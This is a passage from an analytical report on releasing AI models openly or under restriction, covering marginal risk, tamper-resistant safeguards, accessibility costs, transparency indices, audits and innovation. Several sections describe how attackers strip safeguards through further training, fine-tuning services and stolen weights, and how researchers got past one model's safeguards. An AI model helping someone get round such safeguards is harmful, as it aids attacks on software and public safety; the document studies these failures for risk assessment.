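Its baseline, however, was other open-weight models, which set a low standard for safety. One of the strongest that summer was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which the UK's AI Security Institute placed about four months behind the frontier on narrow hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in its tests, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported. Compared with a model like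 that, even a capable model with no working safeguards may add very little risk.

### Safeguards that survive tampering

Publishing weights would be much safer if safeguards could survive further training by an attacker. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to hold up under rigorous testing of this kind, and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of further training. Another team had reported that a model protected by its RepNoise method still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on as many as 10,000 harmful examples.

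Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested both methods using only the kinds of attack that the original developers claimed to resist. Both defences could fail after small changes to the set-up. RepNoise could fail when the same attack was repeated with its training data in random order. The original test used one fixed order, so it missed attacks that succeeded with other orders.

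Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make more modest claims and define them more precisely. They compare a model's safeguards to a household safe with a TL-15 rating, which means that an expert with common burglary tools needs more than 15 minutes to open it. The rating is useful because it specifies both the tools and the time. Their criticism does not rule out safeguards that make attacks harder without stopping the most determined attackers. Newer defences have not done much better. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that simple attacks that need few resources raised the success rate against several of them from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

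All these methods try to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the model from learning it at all, by removing training text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword check approved more than 90% of the documents without further review. In the more selective version of the filter, a small classifier then reviewed some of the rest, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

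On the harder of two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on those topics, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly disabled the safeguards used for comparison.

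The researchers found that a filtered model could still use the missing information when they supplied it. A second safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such text with a search tool could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. It could add more for someone who can find a paper but can't understand it.

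It is also unclear how much filtering raises the cost of an attack. A forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the computing cost of the 10,000 steps at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap but expect good data to be the obstacle. The relatively harmless dataset they trained on cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its test questions, and a dangerous one would probably be harder to assemble. Their models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and the forum post reports no known rigorous study of how resistance to tampering changes with model size.

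Two other results suggest that filtering achieves less when it is partial or applied to other fields. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. A model can apparently learn a good deal from the half that remains. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's hacking score by only about a tenth. A possible explanation, from O'Brien and colleagues, is that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents but fails against broad tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking may be closer to a broad skill, since much of it overlaps with ordinary programming.

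A developer estimating the risk of open weights should therefore assume that trained refusals provide almost no protection. It can assume some protection from thorough filtering of training data in a field such as biology, provided it has tested the filtered model after further training and with access to relevant documents.

### How restricted releases fail

Estimates for restricted release need the same scrutiny. Suppose the developer in the hospital example offers its model only through an API, and one gang in ten gets past the safeguards. Those 100 gangs succeed 5% of the time and the other 900 still succeed 2% of the time, which makes 23 break-ins. If hospitals again prevent a fifth of these, about 18 remain, two fewer than without the model. Restricted release would then reduce the risk slightly, but only because the developer assumed that its safeguards would stop nine gangs in ten.

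Developers have little basis for a number like that. Hosted safeguards can be strict. The Next Web reported that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. But refusing a tester's standard tasks is easier than resisting someone who keeps trying new approaches. O'Brien and colleagues expect filters on a hosted model's inputs to block many attacks but not all of them. OpenAI's researchers also allowed for successful attacks by using a version of o3 without refusals to represent what attackers could extract from the hosted one.

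Monitoring helps only if the developer can recognise misuse. A company checking its own software for flaws and a criminal checking the same software may send identical requests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that closed models are easier for developers to monitor than open ones, but doubt that developers can reliably tell these two users apart. Blocking both would remove some of the defensive benefit that made the API look good in the hospital example.

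Hosted fine-tuning adds a further risk because it lets customers change a model's weights without holding them. Qi and colleagues point out that this can remove a closed model's safeguards too, and that misuse may be hard to spot. Unlike the publisher of open weights, the provider can still cut off access by closing an account, but *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) advises developers not to rely on this. It recommends that, before offering any model for fine-tuning, they test its abilities thoroughly and show that it could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. In effect, this extends worst-case testing to restricted models.

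Finally, someone may steal or leak the weights. Meta limited who could download the first LLaMA in 2023, but the weights soon circulated more widely, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked the year before. Once the weights spread, a restricted release has most of the risks of an open one and few of its benefits, because honest users will generally avoid stolen weights. In the hospital example, a 10% chance that the weights spread to every gang raises the expected number of break-ins from 18.4 to 20.6 (90% of 18.4 plus 10% of 40), enough to cancel the benefit. If a thief kept the weights secret, fewer attackers would have the model, but they would probably be skilled, and defenders would get no warning.

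So a developer has to test a different version of its model for each arrangement, and allow for different failures.

| Arrangement | Version to test | Failures to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| API with monitoring | With safeguards, against determined attempts to get past them | Bypassed safeguards, stolen weights |
| Hosted fine-tuning | After the most harmful training that could get past the provider's checks | Harmful training that looks innocent, stolen weights |
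| Vetted access through an interface | With the looser safeguards that vetted users get | Dishonest users, hijacked accounts, stolen weights |
| Gated download | Without safeguards, after further training | Leaks by recipients |
| Public weights | Without safeguards, after further training and with added tools | Better tools and techniques that appear after release |

The last row is the hardest to estimate because someone who publishes weights has to predict what attackers will be able to do with them years later. The developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards in response to new attacks.

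### When small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues pointed out a weakness of marginal risk in their own study. A series of open-weight releases can bring dangerous abilities within everyone's reach even if no single release makes a clear difference. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one.

Suppose there are 100 successful attacks a year and each new open-weight model raises the number by 5%. Every developer compares its model with those already available and truthfully reports a small increase. After 12 releases there are about 180 attacks a year, although each release added fewer than nine. The total has grown by 80% because each release became part of the baseline for the next.

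Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the baseline moves because the world has changed. By the time the twelfth developer decides, there are already 171 attacks a year, and withholding its model would only prevent about nine more. This is correct for that developer's choice, but all 12 developers could say the same, and together they are responsible for the whole increase. A regulator, or a company that publishes several models a year, controls more than one release and should count their effects together.

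One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. If the limit were 20% above the original 100 attacks, the first three models would pass, at 105, 110 and 116, and the fourth would fail at 122. Its developer could fairly complain that its model added about as many attacks as each of the others had. A fixed baseline also becomes outdated as defences improve, because a model that would have been dangerous in 2026 may do little harm to the better-protected systems of 2028. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. This requires someone to decide what level of risk is dangerous, but a model that reaches that level then counts as dangerous even if others are nearly as risky.

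Another remedy is cumulative review, in which a developer or regulator keeps a running total of the effects of releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model, since a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow. It would also base the level of scrutiny on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeded them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry. This would save effort, but it brings back the problem of the moving baseline, because as closed models improve, a model that would have needed an outside audit last year could qualify for the simplified evaluation this year while being just as dangerous.

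Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety each time before they widen access. Developers could then not justify a release merely by pointing to an earlier one, and they would need evaluations designed for open weights. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that developers still mostly use methods designed for closed models, which miss the risks specific to open ones. They proposed four approaches and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Estimating the total risk from those releases would first require retesting most of the models.

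## Estimating accessibility and transparency: who can use the model and who can examine it

Whether a model has open weights or is offered through an API is often a poor guide to how accessible and transparent it is. Few people can run the largest open-weight models, and several companies that publish weights disclose less about their models' risks than some that keep theirs private.

### What people need besides permission

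In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which is whether people can do anything with it. They divide access into three axes. Resourcing is the hardware, energy and money needed to run or adapt a model. Technical usability includes interfaces, APIs, licences, the skill a user needs, and eligibility rules such as age limits and blocked countries. Utility is whether the model offers what a particular user wants, such as the right language, image input or support for long documents.

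They then compared two open-weight and two restricted models, which were among the best available in early 2025.

| | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Open | Restricted | Restricted |
| Chips for running it oneself | 8 to 12 Nvidia H100s, $200,000 to $300,000 | 8 Nvidia H200s, about $256,000 | Not available | Not available |
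| API price per million tokens, input and output | $5 and $16 | $0.27 and $1.10 | $10 and $30 | $3 and $15 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Languages listed | 8 | About 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Image input | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Longest input, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |

The hardware prices leave out servers, electricity and staff. Someone who only wanted to send requests paid more for Llama than for Claude, and Llama could not read images. DeepSeek v3, also open-weight, was by far the cheapest of the four. An open-weight label would not have helped this user predict a model's price, languages or features.

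A "yes" in the fine-tuning row can mean different levels of access. Anyone with Llama's weights could fine-tune them in any way, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers could fine-tune only as the companies allowed. The language counts come from the developers' own documents and are weak evidence of how well each model handles a particular language, such as Swahili.

Solaiman and colleagues also point out that most improvements in access help attackers too. A chat window lets both nurses and criminals use a model without learning to program. A developer that makes its model easier to use should therefore revisit its safety estimate.

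*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), written for the United Nations University, examines the same gap. Digital public goods are open software, data and content that support the UN's development goals. An alliance of governments and other organisations certifies them, but it had not yet certified any AI systems. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that a system with an open-source licence can remain inaccessible to most people because the data, computing power and expertise are concentrated elsewhere.

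### Running Kimi K3 or paying for it

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to run than either of the open models in that comparison. The company published the weights in July 2026, and they are a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, according to Moonshot's description page, *Kimi K3*. Most of the parameters are divided into 896 groups called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. Because the selection changes from token to token, the computer has to keep all 896 in memory.

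The developers of vLLM, free software for running models, wrote in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) that the easiest way to run Kimi K3 is on eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips. Their installation guide recommends several of these eight-chip machines for production traffic. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 chips for that purpose. Featherless, which sells access to open models on its own servers, estimates that the hardware for K3 costs $740,000. Featherless profits when customers don't buy hardware, so its estimate may be high.

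Through an API, K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Thunder Compute, another cloud company. If a user sends three tokens for every one received, the average price is $6 per million. At that price, $740,000 buys about 123 billion tokens. An organisation that kept the hardware for three years would have to process about 113 million tokens a day to break even, before paying for electricity or engineers. About 1,100 people would use that many if each used 100,000 tokens a day. Moonshot charges a third less for K3.1 Pro, K3's successor. If that model needs the same hardware, the break-even point is 50% higher.

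A clinic with 20 staff, each using 100,000 tokens a day, would pay about $4,400 a year for the K3 API, so it couldn't justify $740,000 of hardware on cost alone. But some organisations have other reasons to run a model themselves. DigitalOcean, which rents out computers, lists control, consistency, reliability and rules about where data may be stored. For example, if the law forbids the clinic to send patient records abroad, it can't use Moonshot's API.

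Open weights still help such a clinic, because any company with enough chips can host the model. The clinic can look for a host in its own country, or one that keeps no records. It could also run a smaller model itself. Solaiman and colleagues note that a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer, though it is less capable than the full model.

Heavy users have more to gain from open weights. Featherless reports that one automated workload cost $7,592 a month with the open-weight GLM 5.2 on four chips reserved for that customer, and would have cost about $150,000 a month through the API for Anthropic's Opus. These are a seller's figures. They also compare two different models, so part of the saving may reflect a difference in quality.

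Self-hosting has become harder as open models have grown. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 needs about 640 gigabytes of memory, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. The weights of the later K3, also open, take up well over twice that much on their own, so fewer organisations can run it.

Each way of using a model shuts out different people:

| Barrier | Running K3 oneself | K3 through an API | A restricted model such as Fable 5.2 |
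|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Nearly everyone except large organisations | People who can't pay for their use | The same, at higher prices |
| Skill | Anyone without engineers who can run a cluster | Few people, if the host offers a chat window | Few people |
| Language | Speakers of languages K3 handles badly, unless someone retrains it | The same | Speakers of languages the model handles badly, until the developer improves it |
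| Country | People who can't buy or rent the chips | People whom every host excludes | People whom the developer or its government excludes |
| Vetting | Nobody | Usually nobody | Nobody for Fable 5.2; most people for Mythos 5.2 |

### When a government withdraws access

Customers can lose access to a restricted model quickly, as happened in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported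 that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

Anthropic cut off access to the model for all users, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the decision, explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and tech industries.

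In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several less capable models it had tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order cut foreign security teams off from Fable 5 while attackers could still get the same help from a model that anyone could download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although the US government's AI testers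 agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong.

A developer estimating how accessible an API will be should therefore consider its government and what it knows about its customers, as well as its own plans. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to verify nationality, but collecting identity documents would have deterred some users and created a privacy risk.

The settlement also meant that users got Fable 5's help with less of their work than before. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

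### Three kinds of transparency

Transparency includes access to the weights, disclosure about training and testing, and visibility of use, meaning that someone can see what people do with the model after release.

A developer can provide one kind of transparency without the others. Anthropic, for example, publishes no weights but has published an analysis of a million conversations with its chatbot. Each kind also helps answer different questions. Weights can help a researcher find out whether a model has a hidden ability, but not whether its developer knew about that ability or how many customers have used it.

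### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best available measure of disclosure is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

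The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their main model, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents with an AI agent's help. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average final score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models.

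Open-weight developers had higher transparency scores on average, but mainly because of IBM. Wan and colleagues' group averages imply a mean of about 50 points for the five open-weight developers and 35 for the other eight. Without IBM, the open-weight average falls to about 39. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30.

The topic scores show where the differences lie. The figures are the percentage of indicators each company satisfied:

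| Company | Weights | Basic facts about the model | How it acquired data | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 75 | 92 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 75 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Meta | Open | 75 | 33 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Open | 75 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Restricted | 25 | 25 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
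| OpenAI | Restricted | 0 | 8 | 60 | 80 | 20 |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored well for disclosing basic facts such as model size and architecture, many of which an expert could learn from the weights anyway. They disclosed much less than Anthropic and OpenAI about risks and safeguards. None of the 13 companies revealed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorised answers.

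The index is an imperfect measure of transparency. In 2025, Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and kept only nine unchanged. The changes often made the indicators stricter, so some of the fall from 58 to 41 must reflect a harder test, though some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for instance, no longer reports the energy it used for training. Every indicator has equal weight, so revealing an organisation chart adds as much to the score as testing for risks before release. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, which suggests that the index partly measures willingness to write one.

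The scores are also dated, because they cover companies' main models as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

### Which audits need the weights

An audit is a structured check of a system, ideally by someone independent of its developer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) identifies which techniques an auditor can use with each kind of access.

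| Access | What the auditor gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any input | Standard tests, attacks written by hand, automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy it | Attacks calculated from the model's internals, study of its mechanisms, fine-tuning |
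| White-box | The weights | The same, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the developer's own test results | Checks of data and methods, tests aimed at gaps in earlier ones |

An auditor can use every technique Casper and colleagues list without taking away a copy of the weights, either through a sufficiently flexible research API or in a secure room at the developer's offices. They compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who visit sites in person.

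Access to a model's internals matters because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can look for signs of pandering in the model's answers, but the model might still pander in conversations nobody tried. Access to the internals also lets the auditor test whether the model represents the user's politics at all while it is working. Finding no trace of them would be stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to them, though the methods for such tests are still imperfect.

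An auditor also needs to fine-tune a model to find abilities that its developer has trained it to hide, as in OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss. The weights are of little use for learning how the developer made the model. Because they had the data, researchers were able to find child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. An auditor with only the weights of DeepSeek R1 could not have done the same for that model.

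*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box audits because they work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and test the system as it behaves in practice. The last advantage is important for restricted models, whose users deal with filters as well as the model. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues would reply that an auditor who can't separate the filter from the model doesn't know which of them stopped a harmful answer. If only the filter stopped it, the model becomes dangerous once someone steals the weights.

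Restricted release can in principle support almost any audit, but the developer decides whether to allow it. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading restricted model that had gone much beyond black-box access. Developers have since offered more access to governments. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give US government evaluators earlier access to new models and their safeguards. University researchers have no such promise. They can download Kimi K3 without asking anyone, but they need a university that can pay for the chips to run it, so limited accessibility also limits transparency.

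Research APIs also have technical problems. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some kinds of internal information, and that designing an API that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem.

### Who sees how people use a model

Open models usually rank above restricted ones on transparency, but their use is less visible, because a developer can monitor a model it hosts but not the copies people download. Monitoring can put customers off, however, and Anthropic admitted that its policy of keeping customers' data for 30 days had a drawback.

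Open-weight developers that also run an API see only part of how their models are used. Moonshot can study its own customers' requests, but those customers may be quite unlike the people who run K3 privately. Criminals and companies that handle medical records both have a reason to avoid Moonshot's servers. Other hosts see some of the remaining traffic, but DigitalOcean notes that many of them do not store it, which protects users' privacy but prevents anyone from studying that traffic for misuse later.

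Developers that can see how their models are used don't necessarily publish that information. Wan and colleagues found that companies satisfied only 25% of the indicators on usage data, and that none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Anthropic did comparatively well because it had published studies of conversations with Claude and the work people use it for. Even then, outsiders depend on the company's choice of what to count. The public therefore often knows little more about the use of a restricted model than about that of an open one. However, a regulator could order a restricted model's developer to reveal more, while a complete record of an open model's use may not exist.

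### Indicators and how they mislead

A developer can't measure accessibility or transparency directly, but it can estimate several related factors. These estimates are more useful when they are for a specific group, such as rural clinics or university safety researchers.

| Good | Indicator | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Total cost of a typical task, by the cheapest permitted route | Prices per token hide differences in how many tokens models use; averages hide large upfront costs |
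| Accessibility | Share of a test group that completes the task unaided | Volunteers are often more skilled than the people they stand for |
| Accessibility | Accuracy in the users' own language, compared with English | A list of supported languages says nothing about quality, and translated tests may miss local needs |
| Accessibility | Share of applicants accepted, and how long they wait | People who expect a refusal never apply |
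| Accessibility | Share of harmless requests that the safeguards block | An average hides professions, such as security work, where most blocks fall |
| Accessibility | Days of interruption, and notice given | A model that vanishes without warning for 18 days is still available 95% of the year |
| Accessibility | Number of downloads | One person may download a model many times and never run it |
| Transparency | Audit techniques open to outsiders who don't need the developer's approval | Some techniques are useless without expensive hardware |
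| Transparency | Number of disclosures about training and testing | A count treats trivial and important facts alike, and nobody may have checked them |
| Transparency | Share of use that someone can observe, and share that they report | Logs can miss the purpose of a request, and more observation means less privacy |

A company can score well on reporting use without telling the public how people use its models. Under the index's rules, it can earn a point by disclosing that it lacks some information and naming whoever holds it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored 80% and 100% on usage data, but both acknowledged that they lack information about how their customers use the models. Such disclosures are honest and help investigators know whom to ask.

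The index is also a poor guide to choosing between release options for the same model. Publishing the weights directly satisfies one of its 100 indicators and may help with a few others about the model's design, so it would barely change a company's score. Yet it would let any outsider with enough hardware fine-tune the model and study its internals. A developer comparing an API with open weights should instead ask which checks a particular outside group could carry out under each option, and whether the developer could block those checks.

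## Estimating innovation: what others build and what developers are paid to invent

"Innovation" covers at least four effects of a release. Other people may build products on the model, scientists may use it for research, and rival developers may face more competition. The release also affects how much money the developer has to train its next model. In a single innovation score, a gain on one of these can hide a large loss on another.

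| Effect | Open release | Restricted release | Hybrid release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Builders can alter the model, host it anywhere and keep it | Builders get a strong model without having to run it, on the developer's terms | Builders who need control use an older or smaller open model; others use the API |
| Research | Anyone with the hardware can change the model and study its internals | Outsiders mostly study its answers | Chosen researchers get deeper access, or everyone gets a smaller model |
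| Competition | Rivals can reuse the work, but may also lose customers to it | Rivals must train their own models | A licence can let small firms compete freely and charge large ones |
| Incentive to invest | Other hosts can undercut the developer | The developer sets the price | The developer sells first and publishes later, or publishes only its weaker models |

### Products built on the model

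A company that has a model's weights can retrain the model on its own records or shrink it to fit a phone. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that open weights let anyone build a "harness", the software that turns a model into a product such as a coding assistant, while closed providers will build only a few. This understates what outsiders can build through an API. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Cursor, which combines several developers' models in one product, and Notion, which built a feature on Anthropic's API. But neither company can stop a supplier from raising its price or retiring a model.

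Downloads are the most common measure of what people do with open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million. Hugging Face counts a download whenever software requests a model file, so a bank that copies a model once and serves it to 50,000 employees adds one download, while an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 a year.

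Usage data rank the models differently. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares of open-model traffic in January 2026. These figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so they may undercount a company like Alibaba that publishes dozens. Lambert and Brand still find the same broad trend in downloads and usage, with Chinese models overtaking American ones in 2025.

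Derivatives seem closer to innovation. Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 for Qwen, with about 200 more appearing every day in 2026. In a Hugging Face table that covers 134,553 of Qwen's derivatives, about 70% are adapters, small files of extra weights that adjust a model for a task, and 21% are fine-tuned models. Another 7% are quantised copies, which store the same model less precisely so that it fits on cheaper machines. Quantising a model is useful but is not invention, and an adapter may be anything from the core of a medical product to a student's homework. Most derivatives probably have few users, since Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of all models on its site had fewer than 200 downloads.

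### Money saved

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares open and closed models using OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which did about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science.

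Nagle and Yue then simulated a switch. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a standard test, and moved all the closed model's traffic to it. Spending fell by about 70%. OpenRouter handles under 1% of the market, so they applied the same percentage reduction to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion, which gave savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

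Customers did not actually save this money. Nagle and Yue estimated their real savings at between $350 million and $1.23 billion, based on what users of open models would have paid for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This is the better measure of what open models were worth that year, but it is probably too low. It assumes that closed models would have cost the same without open competitors, and it leaves out fine-tuned models and those that people run on their own machines. Nagle and Yue accept that the value they left out may be larger than their estimate.

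The larger figure also depends on the assumption that customers who paid more got nothing extra for it. They may have wanted reliability, a supplier they trusted or a model from their own country. Most of the $24.8 billion would have come out of the revenue of closed developers and their hosts, and customers' savings would lead to innovation only if someone spent them on something new.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026. Use of these models still rose nearly fortyfold because total traffic grew so fast. Some customers have switched completely, such as the start-up Lindy, which reportedly saved several million dollars by moving from Claude to DeepSeek. Actual savings are therefore probably much larger now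 than in 2025.

### Research that needs the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) looked for studies that researchers could not have done through an API. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 that needed the weights. They judged whether an API would have been enough for fine-tuning by checking what OpenAI's service allowed.

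| Use of the weights | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a task or field | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Further training on large amounts of general text | 8% | No |
| Combining models, or joining text and images | 8% | No |
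| Testing how hardware runs the model | 1% | No |

In 2021, for example, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a way to adapt a model without updating most of its parameters. Other researchers have cited their paper over 4,000 times. In a safety study, researchers used a model's internals to design images that controlled its answers more than 80% of the time. Miller and colleagues also read 137 papers that used closed models. In nearly all of them, the researchers only sent prompts and studied the answers. Even that work can become impossible to repeat when a developer retires the model.

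The 258 papers show what weights make possible, but not how much of science depends on them, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted open models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) used software to find 157,446 papers since 2023 whose authors had used language models in their research. Among papers that used a single family of models, 44% of those from 2026 used an open-weight one. The share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026.

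Dunivin warns against reading this as a shift towards open science. Chinese models made up about 60% of the open-weight use, and authors at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Many may have chosen Qwen because it was cheap, easy to access or good at Chinese, and some could have done the same work through an API.

A hybrid release could support some of the work that needs weights. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that developers publish small versions of their restricted models. It cites more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used models derived from Meta's Llama, and notes that several of the resulting techniques later reached closed models. Llama is an imperfect precedent because Meta published its main models, not just small versions of them. Some abilities may appear only in large models,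 so researchers could not study them in a small one.

### Competition among developers

Open weights let companies compete to run the same model. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open weights can also help new developers get started. Hugging Face notes that Thinking Machines built the models in its product Tinker entirely on open weights. Thinking Machines has since trained and published Inkling.

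Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that this rivalry lowers costs and stops a few firms from keeping the gains of AI to themselves. Amazon, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and many smaller companies also signed it. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or applications, and cheap models increase demand for all three. This helps explain why so many large companies support the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

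A strong open model can also hurt smaller competitors. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights, shares in two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17% within days. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open models, lost about 1%. Taboga argues that Alibaba and Tencent lost less because they can earn money from AI through their other businesses, while Zhipu and MiniMax depend much more on selling models. If so, free models may drive out small developers and leave the conglomerates in place. The evidence is weak, because chip shares were falling and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating at the same time. Investors might also have reacted the same way to an equally good closed model.

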